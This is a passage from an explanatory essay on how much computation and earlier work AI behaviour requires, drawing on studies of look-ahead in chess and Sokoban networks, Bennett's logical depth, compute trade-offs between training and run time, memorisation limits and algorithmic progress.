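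Language models may mix methods for a different reason. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a model learns to plan for common tasks, such as choosing between "a" and "an", before rarer ones, such as writing couplets. If so, finding that a model plans in one task is weak evidence that it plans in another.

### A few steps or as many as needed

Unlike a search program, which can run for as long as a problem requires, the chess network alone stops after 15 layers, however difficult the position is. With its usual search program restored and enough time, the engine also solves the forgotten puzzles.

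We can't infer how many serial steps a network takes from the number of moves it looks ahead. Cruz found that the attention head in layer 12 can carry information directly from the third or fifth move's square to the first move's square, so the network may process parts of a line in parallel. The Sokoban network, by contrast, builds routes gradually, so longer plans take more rounds. Building a route from both ends reduces the number of rounds because the two halves can grow at the same time.

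The Sokoban network comes closer to open-ended search because it can use extra time, but it also has limits. Its success rate fell slightly when it was given more than 16 extra steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested it on levels larger than those it was trained on, after replacing the part of the network that only worked at the original size. Without further training, it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 that were no larger than the originals. It could solve simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide, but failed on wider ones however long it had to think.

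These results suggest that the network learned a method that partly carries over to new levels, since memorised solutions would not have worked on larger grids. Researchers know less about the chess network, and Cruz suggests testing it on versions of chess with slightly different rules. If it still looked ahead correctly, that would be much stronger evidence of a general method than success on more ordinary chess puzzles.

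### Search written out in words

With a chain of thought, a language model can consider moves one at a time. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) used models' written reasoning to reconstruct which moves they considered while playing four-in-a-row. The models looked less far ahead than people do. Search depth did not help predict how well a model played once the researchers accounted for how many alternatives it considered. For human players, deeper search is the main source of expertise.

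A model's written reasoning may also differ from how it chooses its moves. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model trained by trial and error on noughts and crosses wrote a plan to force a win that required its opponent to reply in the centre, which was already occupied. The researchers note that the model still chose an optimal move. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only two squares were free and, if the players had taken turns as usual, the opponent would win next whichever one the model took.

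In a second game, the model wrote that only one square was empty when there were six, and again chose an optimal move. The researchers think it probably responded to features of the prompt instead of searching from the board it described. They therefore use the network's internal states, rather than its written plan, to decide whether it searches.

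## Whether the work was done earlier, in training or in the data

An AI system may need little computation to produce an answer because the work was already done in training, by another program or by the people who wrote its data. A network that finds strong chess moves without searching may depend on an earlier search. Leela's network, for example, learned to predict which moves a search program would examine most. Language models learn from text whose writers often worked something out and recorded only the result.

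The behaviour doesn't necessarily require that earlier work. For example, filling in the parity table takes 585 years, but a tree of 63 gates gives the same answers without the table.

### Where a lookup table comes from

Scott Garrabrant, who posed the agent-structure problem, does not regard a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample to the idea that agent-like behaviour needs agent-like structure. The table contains no search, but perhaps nobody could produce such a table without searching. A longer version of his conjecture therefore allows the structure to be in any of three places:

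- the program itself;
- the program's causal history;
- the process that brought the program to somebody's attention.

A short program can print every possible lookup table, including the agent-like ones, without any agent having designed them, but someone then has to select the right one. There are 2^8 = 256 tables for yes-or-no questions about a three-bit input, so eight bits are enough to select one. For a 64-bit input there are 2^(2^64) tables, and selecting an arbitrary one takes 2^64 bits, as many as writing it out.

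Block's conversation machine fits the conjecture well, since a team of people composed or selected every reply. The digger wasp is a harder case. It repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, apparently without planning, though natural selection acted on many variations over the wasp's ancestry. Garrabrant would like his definition to include evolution.

If "search" means any process that yields information about outcomes, the conjecture could become trivial, because almost anything that reliably achieves a particular outcome must then have a search behind it. Garrabrant mostly doubts that anyone can define the terms so that the conjecture is true, useful and faithful to the original question.

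### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett developed a more precise way to say that an object must have taken work to produce. He explains it in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). The idea applies to strings of bits, which can encode a lookup table or a network's weights.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Bennett treats that program as the most plausible explanation of the string, because a longer one contains unnecessary assumptions. The program's running time is then the number of steps in the string's most plausible history, and the string is *logically deep* if that number is large.

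A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because no program much shorter than the string of results can produce it, and a program that contains the string prints it at once. Vitányi (2019), in *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines*, contrasts such a "print" program with a string's shortest program, which may take a very long time to run.

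A list of the best moves in every position of some chess endgame is probably deep. A short program containing the rules of chess can compute the list by working backwards from every possible checkmate. A program that only copies out the list is much faster, but it has to contain the list.

The running time of the single shortest program is an unstable measure, because a program one bit longer might be far faster. Bennett's full definition therefore uses two numbers. A string is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be. If *s* is 100, claiming that the string arose in fewer than *d* steps means assuming a coincidence about as unlikely as correctly guessing 100 coin tosses.

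Bennett's *slow-growth law* states that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process is very unlikely to. This is because if an object has a quick and plausible origin, and a quick process turns it into something else, the origin and the process together are a quick and plausible origin for the result.

His example is a flask of sterile nutrient, which does not turn into a bacterial culture by itself. Adding one bacterium is enough to start a culture, because the bacterium carries the results of a long evolution. Its many descendants add little depth because they are copies.

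Suppose a language model quickly prints the endgame list, and the list is deep. The law then implies that the depth was already in the weights or the prompt. Bennett also defines depth *relative* to another object. The list is deep by itself but shallow relative to the weights, because a short, fast program can produce the list from them.

We can conclude from the law that something did a lot of work, but not what did it. The model might have worked through the endgame during training, or it might have learned the moves from a table that somebody else had calculated.

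### What depth cannot tell us

A single short answer is never deep, because a tiny program can print it immediately. For example, we can't infer any earlier work from 105, the answer to the octopus problem. We would need a long list of answers to find evidence of lengthy earlier work.

A shallow object can also have a long history that left no trace. Bennett mentions the sun, whose turbulence probably destroys most details of its past fairly quickly. If a company spent months training a network that ended up answering 0 to every question, no one could infer the months of training from the network's answers.

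Instructions for a long calculation are different from its result. A short program that would run for a century can itself be shallow, because it can be written without being run. Bennett calls such objects "ambitious".

Nobody can calculate logical depth in general. One can prove that a string is deep with exponential effort, but proving that it is shallow would require showing that some fast program for printing it has no shorter equivalent. This cannot be proved, because a shorter program that is still running might eventually print the string. Theorists also lack strong lower bounds here, as they do for circuits. For a real AI system, it is more practical to list the work that people and machines are known to have done.

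### Adding up the work behind a chess player

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, give enough detail to do this for a chess-playing network. They built it as follows:

1. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess, which gave about 530 million different positions.
2. The chess engine Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position, searching ahead to estimate the chance of winning.
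3. They trained a transformer to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move.
4. To play, the network rates each legal move in one forward pass, and a simple program chooses the move with the highest rating.

The paper does not give the total number of arithmetic operations, but a common rule allows a rough estimate. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, count six operations per weight for each token in training, and two when running a model. Each position-move pair takes 79 tokens.

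| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stockfish evaluations | 15.3 billion |
| Stockfish's time on one processor | 8,864 days, or about 24 years |
| Weights in the network | 270 million |
| Examples processed in training | 41 billion |
| Operations in training | about 5 × 10^21 |
| Operations to choose one move among 30 | about 1.3 × 10^12 |

Training therefore took about as many operations as choosing four billion moves. If a player makes 40 moves a game, that is enough for 100 million games.

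The network's rating in fast games on Lichess was 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. Stockfish, using the same 50 milliseconds per legal move, was rated 2713 against programs. The network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, compared with Stockfish's 99.8 per cent. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so the network can't have looked up the rest.

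The network took an average of 57 milliseconds to choose a move, while Stockfish took 1.5 seconds. But the network runs on chips that do a huge number of multiplications in parallel, and its 1.3 trillion operations are probably more than Stockfish performs in 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor core. The earlier work seems to have saved time and sequential steps rather than arithmetic. Ruoss and colleagues say their networks are too slow to do well in computer tournaments that limit computation, and that networks of similar size from Leela's developers, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), play better with fewer operations.

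The network must also do some of the work when it chooses a move. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. The two-layer network solved 55 per cent of the puzzles and the four-layer network solved 41 per cent, while those with eight and sixteen layers solved about 80 per cent. This suggests that the network calculates something from each position, which fits the evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's network.

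### Why the total is not a requirement

Stockfish's 24 years don't measure how much earlier work such play requires. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a small network on data for which Stockfish had 500 milliseconds per move instead of 50. The network solved 83.3 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 84.0 per cent with the shorter time, so ten times as much engine time made no useful difference.

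The total also depends on where one starts counting. Stockfish evaluates positions with a neural network that learned from an earlier version of Stockfish. That version used rules of thumb from human players. The training positions came from human games, and nobody has added up the time those players spent thinking. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, by playing against itself, and the version in the comparison had trained on 44 million of these games.

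The network also had help while it was playing. Another program supplied the legal moves and checked whether a move would cause a draw by repetition. When the network gave each of its five best moves a more than 99 per cent chance of winning, the researchers let Stockfish choose among them, because the network sometimes kept switching between winning plans. "Without search" therefore describes how the network rates moves, but not quite everything the complete player does.

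### Trading training for work at run time

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a given amount of training replaces in Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, which combines a network with a search through possible moves. After training, he varied the size of the search from 1 to 512 positions.

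On a 9 × 9 board, a player trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth of the computation at run time to reach the same strength. A player that needed to search 225 positions could therefore search only one after 100 times as much training. Further training cannot reduce the run-time computation any more in this way, because the player has no search left to remove.

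The result surprised Jones, since running a network once takes so much less computation than training it. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might occur. AlphaZero's training also consists largely of searching. Jones's networks searched 64 positions for each move in training, so more training meant more search had already taken place.

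How much computation to use for training and for each run depends on how often people will use the system. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives a rule for reaching a fixed level of performance with the least total computation. If multiplying training computation by 10^β lets one divide run-time computation by 10^α, then training should receive a fraction α/(α + β) of the total. For the board game Hex, β is 1 and α is about 1.18, so 54 per cent of the computation should go to training and 46 per cent to all the games the system will ever play.

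Estimates for language models are similar but less precise. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied several ways to trade computation in training against computation at run time, including chain of thought. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, they estimated that using 10 to 100 times as much computation at run time could reduce training computation by about a factor of ten.

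MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, compares this with newer results on a test of difficult science questions. To score 70 per cent, models with a tenth of the training computation needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many. This is close to Jones's figure for Hex.

But a token takes more computation in some models than in others. Developers who balance model size against training data typically use about a third as many weights when they have a tenth of the computation for training. Each token then takes about a third as many operations, so the 14-fold increase in tokens is only about a four- or fivefold increase in operations. MIRI also notes that the exchange has limits, so a model with very little training cannot make up for it by writing more.

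### Many attempts by a small model

Another way to spend computation at run time is to let a model try the same question many times. One pass through a model with 70 billion weights costs about as much as 70 passes through a model with one billion. If the small model is right 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of 70 independent attempts is right is

1 − 0.95^70 ≈ 97 per cent.

Roberts and colleagues looked for the best combination of model size, training data and number of attempts. They fitted their formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million weights. They recommend that people who plan to make many attempts use much smaller models, trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per weight. The prediction held up when they trained such models, though all of these were small by current standards.

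The score counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, so it leaves out the work of recognising the right attempt. That work is easy if a computer can check the answer, as with many programming problems. If nobody can tell which of the 70 attempts is correct, the small model has not replaced the large one.

### How much a network can memorise

Training can also save work by storing answers, but a network can store only a limited amount. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training transformers on random data. Random data contain no pattern to learn, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the data increased, the amount each network stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Networks trained on ordinary text memorised until they reached this limit and then began to generalise.

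At that rate, the chess network could store just under a billion bits. Stockfish's evaluations fall into 128 classes, so recording all 15.3 billion of them takes up to seven bits each, or 107 billion bits in total. The network therefore had room for less than 1 per cent of the table it learned from, and must have compressed it.

A network's capacity per weight evidently depends on its design and training, so the figure of 3.6 bits does not apply to every model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about two bits per weight, from experiments with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to its own transformers and found only about 0.8 bits.

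Even the highest of these figures would reduce the number of correct answers needed to rule out a lookup table. By Harwood's formula, Gemma 3 27B would have to give more than six billion correct answers if every weight stored 16 bits, but about 1.5 billion if each stored 3.6 bits. The 3.6-bit figure is a measured average, though, which is weaker evidence than a hard limit on storage.

A limit on total storage is little help in judging whether a model has memorised a particular question. Gemma 3 27B could hold about 97 billion bits at this rate, and a million questions with answers of 1,000 bits per pair would take up only about 1 per cent of that. So although the model certainly hasn't memorised all its training text, it may well have memorised a published test.

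### When a smaller system does the same

A small system that matches a large one lowers the upper bound on what the behaviour requires. The smallest of Ruoss and colleagues' three main chess networks has 9 million weights, a thirtieth as many as the largest, and still solved 88.9 per cent of the puzzles. If only the largest network had been tested, the upper bound for this score would have been much higher.

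In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published a more striking example, the Tiny Recursive Model. It has about 7 million weights and solved roughly 45 per cent of the puzzles in a version of ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle requires the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Several language models with thousands of times as many weights had scored lower.

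The small model runs the same two layers repeatedly, so it needs few weights but many sequential steps. Its success lowers the bound on program size much more than the bound on serial depth. The model also learned only to solve puzzles of this kind. A language model that solves the same puzzles can also answer questions about history, and the small model's size is not evidence of how many weights that broader behaviour needs.

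The same caution applies to estimates of *algorithmic progress*, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes as improvements that let models reach the same capabilities with less computation. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), a podcast interview, Sevilla estimates that the computation needed falls about threefold a year. He also mentions that the programmer Andrej Karpathy had just trained an equivalent of GPT-2 for about $700. Karpathy estimated that the original cost around $100,000 in 2019. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, partly because hardware became cheaper.

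The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher estimate in its title. After two years, a threefold annual fall would reduce the computation required to 1/9 of the original amount, while a sixtyfold annual fall would reduce it to 1/3,600.

One commenter thinks the post overestimates progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the benchmarks, and perhaps also because test questions leak into the training data. The commenter also says that newer models are more likely to have been trained to reason. The post's author replies that such training could itself count as progress, but accepts that the comparison may be unfair if the newer models do more computation at run time. In that case, part of the fall in training computation is a trade for more run-time computation, of the kind Jones measured, rather than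 a reduction in the total.

Training data can also be the product of earlier computation. If a new model took little compute to train but learned partly from text that a larger model wrote, its training compute doesn't include the larger model's work, just as the chess network's training compute doesn't include Stockfish's 24 years of computation.
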